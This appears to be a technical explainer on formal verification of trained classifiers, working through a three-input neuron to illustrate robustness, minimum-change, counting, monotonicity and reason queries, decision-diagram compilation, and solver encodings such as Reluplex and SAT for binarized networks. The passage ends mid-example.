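# General verification queries for trained classifiers: minimum changes, output bounds, counts and comparisons

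## What a verification query asks of a classifier

Formal verification of a classifier means proving mathematically how the classifier behaves on every input in some set. A classifier maps a description of a case to a label. For example, it might label an image "3" or "8" from its pixels, or label a loan application "approve" or "refuse". Each item in the description, such as one pixel or the applicant's income, is a feature. An instance is a description with a value for every feature. During training, a learning algorithm uses example data to set the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters. These numbers are fixed after training, so a verifier (a program that tries to prove facts about the classifier) can treat the classifier as an ordinary mathematical function.

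Most research on verifying classifiers is about whether a small change to a given input can change its label. People who use classifiers, or are affected by their decisions, also have other questions, such as how much of an application would have to change to get a different answer, what share of all possible applications would pass, and whether two applicants who differ only in sex would get the same answer. A verification query is any question of this kind, stated precisely enough that its answer can come with a proof or a bound on the error.

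### A classifier with eight possible inputs

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to examine completely. It is a single neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. This one has three features, A, B and C, each either 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 exactly when

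1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

An output of 1 means "accept" and 0 means "reject". Three binary features allow eight instances, so we can compute the neuron's output for each one with simple arithmetic. The last column gives the smallest number of features that must change to flip the output.

| A | B | C | Score | Score minus 0.52 | Output | Fewest changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.52 | 0 | 1 |
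| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | −1.57 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | −0.62 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.42 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1.58 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.53 | 1 | 1 |

Shi and colleagues observe that the decimals encode a simple rule: the neuron outputs 1 when a majority of the conditions "A is 1", "B is 1" and "C is 0" hold. So when C is 0, at least one of A and B must be 1, and when C is 1, both must be. Any other weights that produced the same output column would define the same classifier, as far as labels go.

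The table also shows how proof differs from testing. Running the neuron on all eight instances proves every fact in the table, while testing it on only five establishes nothing certain about the other three. For larger classifiers, a tester can search for failures with methods such as projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges an input in the direction that most reduces support for the correct label. Such a search can miss failures, so finding none doesn't prove that none exist. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest for neural network verifiers that includes a set of problems called SoundnessBench. Its designers hid failures in some of these problems that projected gradient descent has trouble finding.

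A verifier must therefore cover all the inputs in question without running them one at a time. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the usual form of its task. Write f for the classifier, P for a condition on the input and Q for a condition on the output. The property to prove is

for every x: if P(x), then Q(f(x)).

The verifier looks for a counterexample, an x that satisfies P while f(x) violates Q. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

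### Local robustness and five wider kinds of query

Local robustness is the familiar case. Fix an instance x and a distance ε, and require that no input within that distance of x gets a different label:

for every x′: if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x).

Here d measures the distance between two inputs. For images, researchers often take d to be the largest change to any single pixel. For yes-or-no features, the natural choice is the Hamming distance, which is the number of features on which two instances differ. The neuron is locally robust at (A, B, C) = (1, 1, 0) for a Hamming distance of 1, because it also outputs 1 for all three neighbours of that instance. It is not robust there for a distance of 2, because it outputs 0 for (0, 0, 0).

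The other kinds of query relax some part of this formula. The imaginary journal in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) provides everyday examples. A trained classifier accepts or rejects the journal's papers, and a rejected author demands an explanation.

An existence query drops the reference instance and looks for any input at all that combines some condition with some label c:

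is there an x with P(x) and f(x) = c?

The journal's editor might want to know whether the classifier would accept any paper without a single reference. For the neuron, an accepted instance with C = 1 exists, namely (1, 1, 1), but none exists with C = 1 and A = 0. A positive answer comes with an example, and a negative one is a proof about every input that meets the condition. In practice, other questions are also rewritten as questions of existence. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current standard file format for such problems, in which a query consists of assertions and the answer is whether some input makes them all true at once. To prove that something never happens, a user describes the unwanted event in the query, and the proof succeeds if the verifier shows that no input produces it. For example, a query in ACAS Xu, an early benchmark from aircraft collision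 avoidance, can test whether the network ever advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

Sometimes a yes or no is too little, and the user wants the best or worst value of some quantity. One such optimisation query asks for the minimum change required:

r(x) = the smallest d(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where d is the Hamming distance. In the journal, the answer might be that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have got the paper accepted. For (1, 1, 0) the answer is 2. The majority rule explains why: all three votes go the same way there, so one changed vote still leaves a majority of two. Shi and colleagues call r(x) the robustness of the decision, and the name is apt, since r(x) is greater than k exactly when the classifier is locally robust at x for Hamming distance k. One can therefore find r(x) by raising k from 1 until a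 differently labelled instance turns up. If the classifier gives every input the same label, none ever does, and Shi and colleagues set r(x) to infinity.

The other common optimisation query concerns the score behind the label:

the largest (or smallest) s(x) over all x with P(x).

An editor could use an output-range query to find the highest score that any paper of more than ten pages can reach. For the neuron, let s(x) be the score minus the threshold. With C fixed at 1, s(x) ranges from −1.57 to 0.53. The label alone doesn't show how wide the margin is. Output ranges matter most when the output is a quantity in its own right. Ladner and colleagues list networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component. The queries require the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the sensor readings lie within given ranges.

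Counting queries replace "is there one?" with "how many?". Barceló and colleagues start from a partial instance y, which fixes some features and leaves the rest open, and call every way of filling in the rest a completion:

the number of completions x of y with f(x) = 1.

Their editor tells the author that the journal accepts only one in twenty papers that do not cite it. With C fixed at 1, the neuron accepts one of four completions; with nothing fixed, it accepts four of eight. Such a count gives every combination of values equal weight. Barceló and colleagues note that it is a probability only if the open features are independent and uniformly distributed. The features of real journal submissions hardly ever are, so the acceptance rate in the journal's records could differ widely from the share of completions accepted.

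Averages over all inputs belong with counting. Shi and colleagues define the robustness of a whole classifier with n binary features as the mean of r(x) over its 2ⁿ instances. Six of the neuron's instances need one change and two need two, so its robustness is (6 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 8 = 1.25. Averages call for different methods from minimum changes because one differently labelled neighbour is enough to show that r(x) = 1, but no single example can establish a mean.

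In all these queries only one input varies. A relational query lets two vary together:

are there x and x′ with R(x, x′) and f(x) ≠ f(x′)?

R specifies how the two inputs relate, for example that two papers are identical except for the author's university. If R requires that x and x′ differ only in C, then (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) form a counterexample, because the neuron accepts the first and rejects the second. The neuron classifies the two inputs differently in two of the four possible pairs. Unlike local robustness, this query doesn't require anyone to name a suspicious instance beforehand, since the verifier searches all pairs.

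Monotonicity, also a relational property, holds for a feature if raising that feature, with all else equal, never lowers the output. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, check it by writing the classifier into the problem twice, with separate variables for each copy, and looking for a pair of inputs that violates monotonicity. The table shows that the neuron's output never falls when A or B rises and never rises when C does, as expected from the signs of its weights. The competition includes monotonicity queries from real applications, such as networks that estimate how many rows a database search will return.

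Queries about reasons, finally, take a decision as given and look for what lies behind it. A sufficient reason for the label of x is a set S of its features such that

for every x′: if x′ agrees with x on S, then f(x′) = f(x),

and no feature can leave S without breaking this. The rejected author might hear that the paper had more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that nothing else about it mattered. The neuron's decision on (1, 1, 0) has three sufficient reasons: A = 1 with B = 1, A = 1 with C = 0, and B = 1 with C = 0. Its decision on (1, 1, 1) has only the first of these. Such reasons can be startlingly short. In a network that Shi and colleagues trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, three white pixels fixed the label of one zero, whatever the other 253 pixels showed.

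A necessary reason is a minimal condition on the features of x that one can violate in a way that changes the label. For (1, 1, 0), one necessary reason is "A = 1 or B = 1". Violating it requires setting both features to 0, and the neuron then rejects. For (1, 1, 1), "A = 1" alone is a necessary reason. The first condition involves two features and the second involves one, matching the last column of the table. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) shows that, in general, a necessary reason identifies a shortest way to flip a decision exactly when no other necessary reason is shorter.

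### When the table is too long to write

The digit images of Shi and colleagues have 16 by 16 pixels, each black or white, so a table of every possible image has 2²⁵⁶ rows, or about 10⁷⁷. Filling it in at a billion billion rows per second would take more than 10⁵¹ years. Even narrower questions can involve too many images to check one by one. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) studies local robustness when at most a few pixels may change. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five, and each choice allows infinitely many images because the chosen pixels may take any shade of grey. To avoid checking every image, one can translate the classifier once into a decision diagram, a graph that merges the repeated parts of the table, or give each question to a solver.

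A solver is a general program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints. It returns such values or reports that none exist, unless it runs out of time first. SAT (satisfiability) solvers handle true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers also handle, among other things, real numbers and linear inequalities between them. Devos and colleagues give the example "B is false, or R is greater than 5", which a solver can satisfy with B true and R = 9, or with B false and R = 3. Mixed-integer programming solvers work with linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. They can also maximise or minimise a linear expression, which suits optimisation queries. To check whether the neuron ever accepts with C = 1 and at most one of A and B equal to 1, one would give a solver the neuron's inequality together with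 C = 1 and A + B ≤ 1. No values satisfy all three constraints, which proves that the neuron never accepts such an input.

How far to trust a verifier's answer depends on whether the verifier is sound and complete. It is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every query. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use a weaker definition of completeness, which requires only that the verifier certify every true property. They point out that a plain search for counterexamples that answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete in this sense, because a true property has no counterexamples. Its "true" answers don't prove anything, however, because it also certifies false properties when it misses their counterexamples.

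Sound methods usually trade completeness against speed. According to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), exact translations into solver constraints are sound and complete but fail to scale to large networks, while methods that overestimate the range of possible outputs are fast and sound but raise false alarms. The last query, with C = 1 and at most one of A and B equal to 1, shows how a false alarm arises. A method that bounds each feature separately ignores the link between A and B, lets both be 1, and gets an upper bound of 0.53 on the margin, which suggests the neuron might accept. The true maximum is −0.42. Splitting the problem by the value of A removes the false alarm, because the margin is at most −0.62 when A = 0 and is −0.42 when A = 1, which forces B to 0. Branch and bound, the leading approach for neural networks,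 repeats this step wherever a bound is inconclusive.

In the competition, a correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150. When tools disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, since anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check and may depend on other software. Deng and colleagues, for instance, prove their method sound on the assumption that the mixed-integer solver it calls is sound, and Szász and colleagues warn that the heuristics inside such solvers can break soundness.

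The program that runs can also differ from the function on paper, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the result. Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit this to mislead every verifier they tested. In Roy and colleagues' query format, a user can declare the numbers to be real, which lets the solver ignore rounding and makes the risk explicit. Rounding can't change the neuron's classifications, because its closest score is 0.42 from the threshold, far more than any rounding error in a sum of three such numbers.

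## Compiling classifiers into decision diagrams, 2003 to 2020

Knowledge compilation translates a function once into a form that makes many questions about it quick to answer. A compiled classifier keeps only the label of every instance, not the weights or probabilities behind it. In *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2003), Chan and Darwiche compiled naive Bayes classifiers to find out, for example, whether two classifiers agree on every instance and, if not, on how many they differ, without checking the instances one by one.

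A naive Bayes classifier estimates the probability of a class from several pieces of evidence, which it treats as independent of each other among cases of the same class. Chan and Darwiche's example combines three pregnancy tests and answers "yes" when the probability of pregnancy is at least 0.9. If we measure probability in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the calculation becomes a sum:

prior log-odds + weight of result 1 + weight of result 2 + weight of result 3 ≥ 2.197.

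The prior is the probability before any test, and 2.197 is the log-odds of 0.9. The three-feature neuron, 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52, also compares a sum with a threshold (a step activation), so their algorithm works on it.

### Building the diagram for the neuron

An ordered decision diagram starts at a single node, the root, and ends at one of two endpoints, "accept" or "reject". Each node except the endpoints tests one feature and has one outgoing edge for each value of that feature. To classify an instance, one starts at the root and follows the edges that match the instance's values to an endpoint. All paths test the features in the same order, though a path may skip a feature that makes no difference.

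With the test order A, B, C, the outcome for each value of C depends only on the running total after the tests of A and B.

| A | B | Total so far | Total if C = 1 | What remains to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.10 | 1.05 | nothing: accept |
| 1 | 0 | 1.15 | 0.10 | accept if C = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | −0.10 | accept if C = 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −1.05 | nothing: reject |

The two middle rows have different totals, but the output depends on C in the same way in both, so both paths can lead to one shared node that tests C. The top and bottom rows need no test of C. The diagram has four tests, while a full decision tree would have seven. Below, B₁ is the test of B after A = 1, and B₀ is the test of B after A = 0.

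| Node | If the feature is 0 | If the feature is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A (root) | go to B₀ | go to B₁ |
| B₁ | go to C | accept |
| B₀ | reject | go to C |
| C | accept | reject |

In a large classifier, the builder must detect matching sub-graphs without writing out every completion. Chan and Darwiche give each node an interval of running totals for which its sub-graph is correct. Node C accepts when C = 0, so the total on arrival must be at least 0.52. It rejects when C = 1, so the total minus 1.05 must be below 0.52. Node C is therefore correct for any total from 0.52 up to, but not including, 1.57. Suppose the builder creates this node after A = 1 and B = 0. When it later arrives with A = 0 and B = 1, the total is 0.95, which lies in the interval, so it draws an edge to the existing node without exploring further.

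The builder computes these intervals from the endpoints back to the root. The root's interval gives the constants that can be added to every score without changing any label. For the neuron, it runs from −0.43 up to, but not including, 0.42. Equivalently, the threshold could be anywhere above 0.10 and up to 0.95. In the pregnancy example, the prior is 0.87, and Chan and Darwiche calculate that any value from 0.684 to just under 0.970 gives the same classifier, so someone unsure of the prior can tell whether the uncertainty matters.

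The merging also limits the size of the diagram. After k of n binary features there are 2ᵏ partial instances, so the diagram needs at most 2ᵏ nodes at depth k. The remaining n − k features can add at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ different amounts to the running total. As the running total rises, each resulting sum crosses the threshold once, so there are at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1 different ways the remaining features can determine the decision. The number of nodes at depth k can't exceed the smaller of these two limits, which are about equal halfway down the diagram. Adding up the depths gives O(2^(n/2)) nodes and a running time of O(n 2^(n/2)), where O(...) means "at most a constant times this" for large n. With 50 binary features there are about 10¹⁵ instances, while 2²⁵ is only about 34 million, and Chan and Darwiche judged it practical to compile classifiers of that size.

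Their diagrams were often much smaller than the bound. A mushroom classifier with 22 features, most of which take more than two values, has about 10¹⁴ instances. The bound was about 10⁸ nodes, but the best diagram had 43,638. Chan and Darwiche attribute such reductions to probability tables full of zeros and ones. Randomly generated classifiers lack this structure, and their diagrams came much closer to the bound. With 30 binary features, they averaged about 66,000 nodes against a limit of 98,317. The order of the features also affects the diagram's size, but for the real classifiers, the worst order tried gave a diagram at most about twice the size of the best. Building a diagram of about 60,000 nodes took less than five seconds.

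Once the diagram exists, many operations take time proportional to its size. Counting accepted instances starts at the endpoints and works upwards. Node C accepts one of its two completions. B₁ accepts three of four (two through "accept" and one through C), B₀ accepts one of four, and the root accepts 3 + 1 = 4 of eight. Comparing two diagrams with the same feature order takes time proportional to their combined size. Chan and Darwiche suggest using this comparison to check whether rounding a classifier's parameters changes any label, or whether adding a new medical test could ever change a diagnosis.

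### Minimum changes and monotonicity

Shih, Choi and Darwiche's *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) used compiled diagrams to verify how classifiers behave, with case studies including medical diagnosis and educational assessment. Shi and colleagues, a team that includes all three researchers, credit the paper with an algorithm that finds the minimum change required, r(x), in time proportional to the size of the diagram.

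For an accepted instance x, the algorithm gives "reject" the value 0, because a path that ends there has already changed the label. It gives "accept" the value ∞, because no further change can help. Each node then gets the value

r(node) = the smaller of r(child for x's own value) and 1 + r(child for the other value).

Keeping the instance's value costs nothing, and changing it costs one. If the diagram skips a feature, the feature keeps its value for free. For a rejected instance, the two endpoints swap values. Here is the calculation for (A, B, C) = (1, 1, 0), from the bottom of the diagram to the top:

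| Node | Keep the value | Change the value | r(node) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | accept: ∞ | reject: 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| B₁ | accept: ∞ | node C: 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| B₀ | node C: 1 | reject: 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| A | node B₁: 2 | node B₀: 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |

The answer is 2, which matches the table of all eight instances. The calculation also shows which changes work. Following every choice that achieves the minimum leads to (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The values at B₁ and B₀ both depend on the value at C, which the algorithm computes only once because the two nodes share C. In a large diagram, a huge number of paths can run through the same node, but the algorithm still makes only one comparison there.

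One can also use the same diagram to check monotonicity, meaning that raising a feature never turns an acceptance into a rejection. For each node that tests the feature, the check follows paths down from both children together, giving every later feature the same value on both paths. It finds a violation if the path from the 0 child ends at "accept" and the path from the 1 child ends at "reject". For feature A, the children are B₀ and B₁, and there is no violation because B₀ leads to "reject" when B = 0 and B₁ leads to "accept" when B = 1. For feature C, the 0 child is "accept" and the 1 child is "reject", which is a violation. The path through A = 1 and B = 0 gives two instances that show it, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The check in the opposite direction succeeds for C, since raising C never turns a rejection into an acceptance.

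A diagram with s nodes has at most s² pairs of nodes, and the procedure needs to examine each pair only once. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, give this quadratic bound for diagrams with binary features and credit it to Horiyama and Ibaraki. The problem can be far harder when the classifier is given as a Bayesian network rather than a diagram. A Bayesian network is a probabilistic model that allows more complicated dependencies between features than naive Bayes does. *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* (2004) proves that deciding either of two forms of monotonicity on such a network is coNP^PP-complete. Roughly, this means that one must rule out every possible counterexample, and checking even one candidate can require a count over exponentially many cases. Compiling the network into a diagram doesn't remove this difficulty,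 because the compilation may itself take exponential time.

### From one neuron to a network

A neural network has layers of neurons, with the outputs of one layer serving as inputs to the next. Shi and colleagues study networks in which every input is 0 or 1 and every neuron has a step activation. Each neuron then maps zeros and ones to a zero or a one, and so does the network as a whole. Their method has three steps:

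1. Compile each neuron separately into a decision diagram, with Chan and Darwiche's algorithm.
2. Turn each diagram into a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates, and connect the circuits in the same way as the neurons.
3. Compile the connected circuit into one diagram for the whole network.

The connected circuit already computes the right label for any input, but facts about the network as a whole can be hard to see in it. Suppose we add a second neuron that outputs 1 only when A and B are both 0, and a final neuron that outputs 1 only when the original and second neurons both do. Those two neurons can each output 1 on some input, but never on the same one, because the original neuron rejects whenever A and B are both 0. The final neuron therefore always outputs 0, although no single part of the circuit shows this. Compiling the whole circuit reduces it to the endpoint "reject".

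Two properties of a circuit rule out such surprises and make common questions quick to answer. The circuits here apply "not" only to inputs. A circuit is decomposable if the parts that feed an "and" gate never share a variable. Checking whether any input makes a decomposable circuit output 1 takes time proportional to the circuit's size, because an "and" gate can output 1 exactly when each of its parts can. The connected circuit in the example isn't decomposable, because both parts depend on A and B.

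Determinism makes counting fast. It requires that whenever an "or" gate outputs 1, exactly one of its inputs is 1. "A or B" is not deterministic, because A and B can both be 1. Each is 1 in two of the four combinations, so adding their counts gives 4 and counts A = B = 1 twice. The equivalent formula "A, or else not-A and B" is deterministic and gives the correct count of 2 + 1 = 3. In a decomposable and deterministic circuit, counts are multiplied at "and" gates and added at "or" gates. The inputs of each "or" gate must also contain the same variables, a condition called smoothness. In the example, "A" does not contain B, but its count of 2 already includes both values of B. Every ordered decision diagram is decomposable and deterministic, since each node means "the feature is 1 and the rest follows this branch, or the feature is 0 and the rest follows that one".

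For whole networks, Shi and colleagues use sentential decision diagrams, which branch on groups of features instead of one feature at a time. Some functions need exponentially fewer nodes in this form than in an ordered decision diagram. The compiler starts with a small diagram for each input and works through the circuit gate by gate, combining diagrams as it goes. Combining two diagrams with "and" or "or" takes time proportional to the product of their sizes, but a long series of these steps can still produce an exponentially large diagram.

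Shi and colleagues applied the method to networks that tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. They trained each network with smooth activations, which suit learning algorithms, and then replaced these with step functions. The network for zeros and ones was 98.74% accurate and compiled exactly into a sentential diagram of 5,900 nodes. The diagram showed that most pixels can push the decision in only one direction, and it identified the pixels that have no effect on it. Some of these lie on the right and bottom borders, where the network's small sliding filters never reach. Others lie nearer the middle and feed into a single second-layer filter whose output does not affect the label.

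They also trained two networks of the same design to separate ones from twos, from different random starting parameters. The networks were 98.18% and 96.93% accurate. The recurrence gave a mean minimum change over the test images of 4.47 pixels for the more accurate network and 2.61 for the other. For some test images, changing a single pixel flipped the less accurate network's label.

### Whole-number weights

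The O(n 2^(n/2)) bound on compiling a neuron is of little use for a 256-pixel image, since 2¹²⁸ is about 3 × 10³⁸. Shi and colleagues obtain a much better bound when the weights and the threshold are whole numbers. Let W be the sum of their absolute values. The running totals are then also whole numbers, and at most about 2W of them matter. The compiler can build a grid with a row for each feature and a column for each possible total. Each cell is a node with two edges to the next row. The edge for a feature value of 0 leads to the same column, and the edge for 1 leads to the column shifted by the feature's weight. The diagram has O(nW) nodes and takes O(nW) time to build.

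The three-feature neuron has an equivalent with whole-number weights, A + B − C ≥ 1, for which W = 4. After A and B, the possible totals are 0, 1 and 2. The two paths that share node C now have the same total, 1, so the builder can match them without an interval.

If the weights have decimals, one can multiply everything by a power of ten and drop the remaining decimals. Each extra digit kept makes W about ten times larger, so the grid grows exponentially with the number of digits. It grows only mildly with the number of features. For example, 256 weights with an average size of 1, kept to two decimal places, give a W of roughly 25,600 and a grid of several million cells, times a constant factor.

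Shi and colleagues measured the effect of precision on single neurons with 256 inputs, trained from ten random starts to tell zeros from ones. The neurons averaged 98.6% accuracy with two digits of precision and about 97.8% with one. The size of the diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits of precision, and at five digits all ten runs ran out of memory. Averages over all 45 pairs of digit classes showed a similar pattern.

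This makes a good case for using low-precision neurons from the start, but it is a weaker way to verify a high-precision neuron already in use. Two classifiers can be equally accurate on test images and still disagree on many other inputs, so a proof about the shortened weights may not hold for the original ones. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the shortened version or prove separately that the two always agree.

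### The cost of compiling and what it buys

The main objection to compilation is that the diagram can be exponentially large, so the method may fail before any query is run. Shih and colleagues prove that compiling even a naive Bayes classifier is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for all cases would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method. Their proof uses the problem of splitting a list of positive whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. They construct a classifier with one binary feature per number, which adds the number to the score if the feature is 1 and subtracts it if the feature is 0. The classifier accepts only scores above 0. Flipping every feature reverses the sign of the score, so the classifier accepts exactly half of all instances unless some instance scores 0, which happens only when the numbers can be split equally.

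For the numbers 1, 2 and 4, no equal split exists, and the classifier accepts four of the eight instances. For 1, 2 and 3, the split 1 + 2 = 3 gives two instances a score of 0, so the classifier accepts only three. Counting accepted instances on a diagram is fast, so a fast compiler would provide a fast way to test whether a given list of numbers has an equal split.

*Explaining Classifiers* (Shih, 2019) compares ways of representing a classifier by when they require computation. Keeping the classifier in its original form requires none up front but may make every query slow. Another option is to translate it into logical constraints for a SAT solver. A decision diagram can take a long time to build, but many queries then take time linear or quadratic in its size. Shih also limits the computation by compiling only a network's labels for images within a certain number of pixel changes of a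 chosen image, so the results hold only for those images. For a 16 by 16 image and up to six changes, that still covers about 378 billion images.

The reply to the objection is that one compilation serves many queries. For example, Shih and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier to tell Republican from Democratic members of the US House of Representatives by 16 of their votes. It was 91.0% accurate and compiled into 630 nodes. They found that it isn't monotone and that its decisions have 506 different sufficient reasons in total. It correctly labelled one congressman a Republican, and that decision had 30 sufficient reasons, the shortest involving nine votes. He could also have reversed four of his seven yes-votes and kept the same label. Finding all the sufficient reasons for one decision took about 0.02 seconds on average.

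In *Compiling Neural Network Classifiers into Boolean Circuits for Efficient Shap-Score Computation*, Bertossi and León later compiled a binary network into a deterministic and decomposable circuit to calculate Shap scores, which divide the credit for an output among the features. They report that this is far faster than computing the scores by running the original network as a black box.

The reply has limits, because some questions stay hard even on a diagram. For instance, a function can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, so listing them all may take exponential time. The reply also doesn't help someone who has only one question to ask, or who retrains the classifier every day and would have to compile it again each time.

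Researchers can compile more kinds of classifiers than they could in 2003. *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) extended the approach to Bayesian networks in general, with guarantees on time and size, and others have since compiled random forests. Shi and colleagues concede that solvers scale better for a single minimum-change query, but they see the advantage of compilation in questions that depend on all instances at once, such as counts and averages.

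## Putting one question at a time to a solver, from 2016

A single question about a network can be given directly to a solver, without compilation. The solver receives constraints that describe the network's computation, the inputs the question covers, and the negation of the property to prove, so any solution contains a counterexample.

A network's weighted sums are linear equations, which solvers handle well, so the difficulty comes from the activation functions. The common rectified linear unit, or ReLU, takes a weighted sum s. If s is positive, the unit is active and outputs s. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. If we knew which units were active, the network would be a linear function, and a linear programming solver could answer the query quickly. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

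In 2016, Bastani and colleagues wrote robustness as a system of constraints but solved only a linear approximation of that system, according to *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017). *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

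### Two ways to encode a ReLU

Katz and colleagues represent each ReLU by two variables, its weighted sum s and its output z, with the constraint z = max(0, s). Their solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear inequalities that starts from arbitrary values and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex also allows s and z to violate the ReLU constraint at first and repairs them later.

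Their example network has one input x and computes y = relu(x) + relu(−x). The query is whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0 and makes four repairs:

| Repair | x | s₁ | z₁ | s₂ | z₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise y to 0.5, and z₁ with it | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Make s₁ agree with z₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
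| Restore s₁ = x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restore s₂ = −x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Every constraint now holds, and x = 0.5 is the answer. Reluplex found it without splitting the problem into cases where a unit is active or inactive. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times, creating one case with s ≥ 0 and another with s ≤ 0. After each split, it recalculates the bounds on other variables, which often shows that further units must be active or inactive. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to determine whether each of the rest was active.

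Reluplex was tested on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. Together the networks take up less than 3 MB and could replace a lookup table of over 2 GB. Each has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered each one within 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, answered three, and none of the four general SMT solvers answered more than two.

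Harder properties took much longer. One states that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in a total of about 110 hours and timed out on the other four. It also found counterexamples to a related property in 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are designed to favour their previous advice, so the mistake was in the specification. They caution that they can't guarantee Reluplex's soundness, because it uses rounded arithmetic for speed.

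Mixed-integer programming instead encodes the choice between active and inactive with a variable t that must be 0 or 1:

z ≥ s,  z ≥ 0,  z ≤ s + Mt,  z ≤ M(1 − t).

M is a constant no smaller than the largest absolute value s can take. With t = 0, the constraints force z = s, which is possible only if s is not negative. With t = 1, they force z = 0, which is possible only if s is not positive.

The choice of M matters because the solver usually begins by letting t take any value from 0 to 1. This relaxation allows z to be as high as (s + M)/2. When s = 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxed problem allows 0.5 if M = 1 and 50 if M = 100. With tight bounds on each weighted sum, the solver therefore needs much less splitting.

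### Binarized networks as SAT formulas

In a binarized network, every weight and unit output is +1 or −1. Each unit also rescales its weighted sum, using real numbers, before taking the sign. Narodytska and colleagues show that this rescaling only moves the threshold. The sum of the +1s and −1s is a whole number, so they can round the threshold to one without changing any output. In one of their examples, a unit outputs +1 when x₁ − x₂ is at least about −1.27, which they round to −1. Only x₁ = −1 with x₂ = +1 gives a smaller value, so the unit computes "x₁ is +1 or x₂ is −1".

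In general, each unit checks whether at least D of its conditions hold. The three-feature neuron from Shi and colleagues works the same way, with D = 2 and the conditions "A is 1", "B is 1" and "C is 0". A SAT formula can count conditions with a sequential counter. Let r(i, j) mean that at least j of the first i conditions hold. Then

r(i, j) = r(i − 1, j) or (condition i and r(i − 1, j − 1)).

For the neuron, r(3, 2) is true if A and B are both 1, or if C is 0 and at least one of A and B is 1. This is the majority rule again, written with only "and", "or" and "not".

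The resulting formula describes the network exactly. Narodytska and colleagues used it to test robustness on 200 images from each of three sets of handwritten digits. For ordinary digits, when each pixel could change by at most 1, the SAT encoding settled 180 queries and an integer programming encoding settled 130. They also split the formula after the network's first block of layers. The solver picks a possible output of the first block and checks whether the remaining layers can turn it into a wrong label. If they can't, it rules out every block output that fails for the same reason. On rotated digits, this raised the number of settled queries from 179 to 197.

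A settled query can end in either a proof of robustness or a counterexample. When the allowed change rose from 1 to 5, the number of queries settled with the SAT encoding on ordinary digits rose from 180 to 191, but the number of images proved robust fell from 138 to 3.

### The range of an output

A solver can also use the same constraints to bound a network's output. In *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) look for the highest and lowest outputs of a ReLU network when the inputs satisfy given linear inequalities. Their tool, Sherlock, returns an interval that contains every possible output and extends past the true range by at most a chosen tolerance δ at each end.

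Consider the network

y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁),

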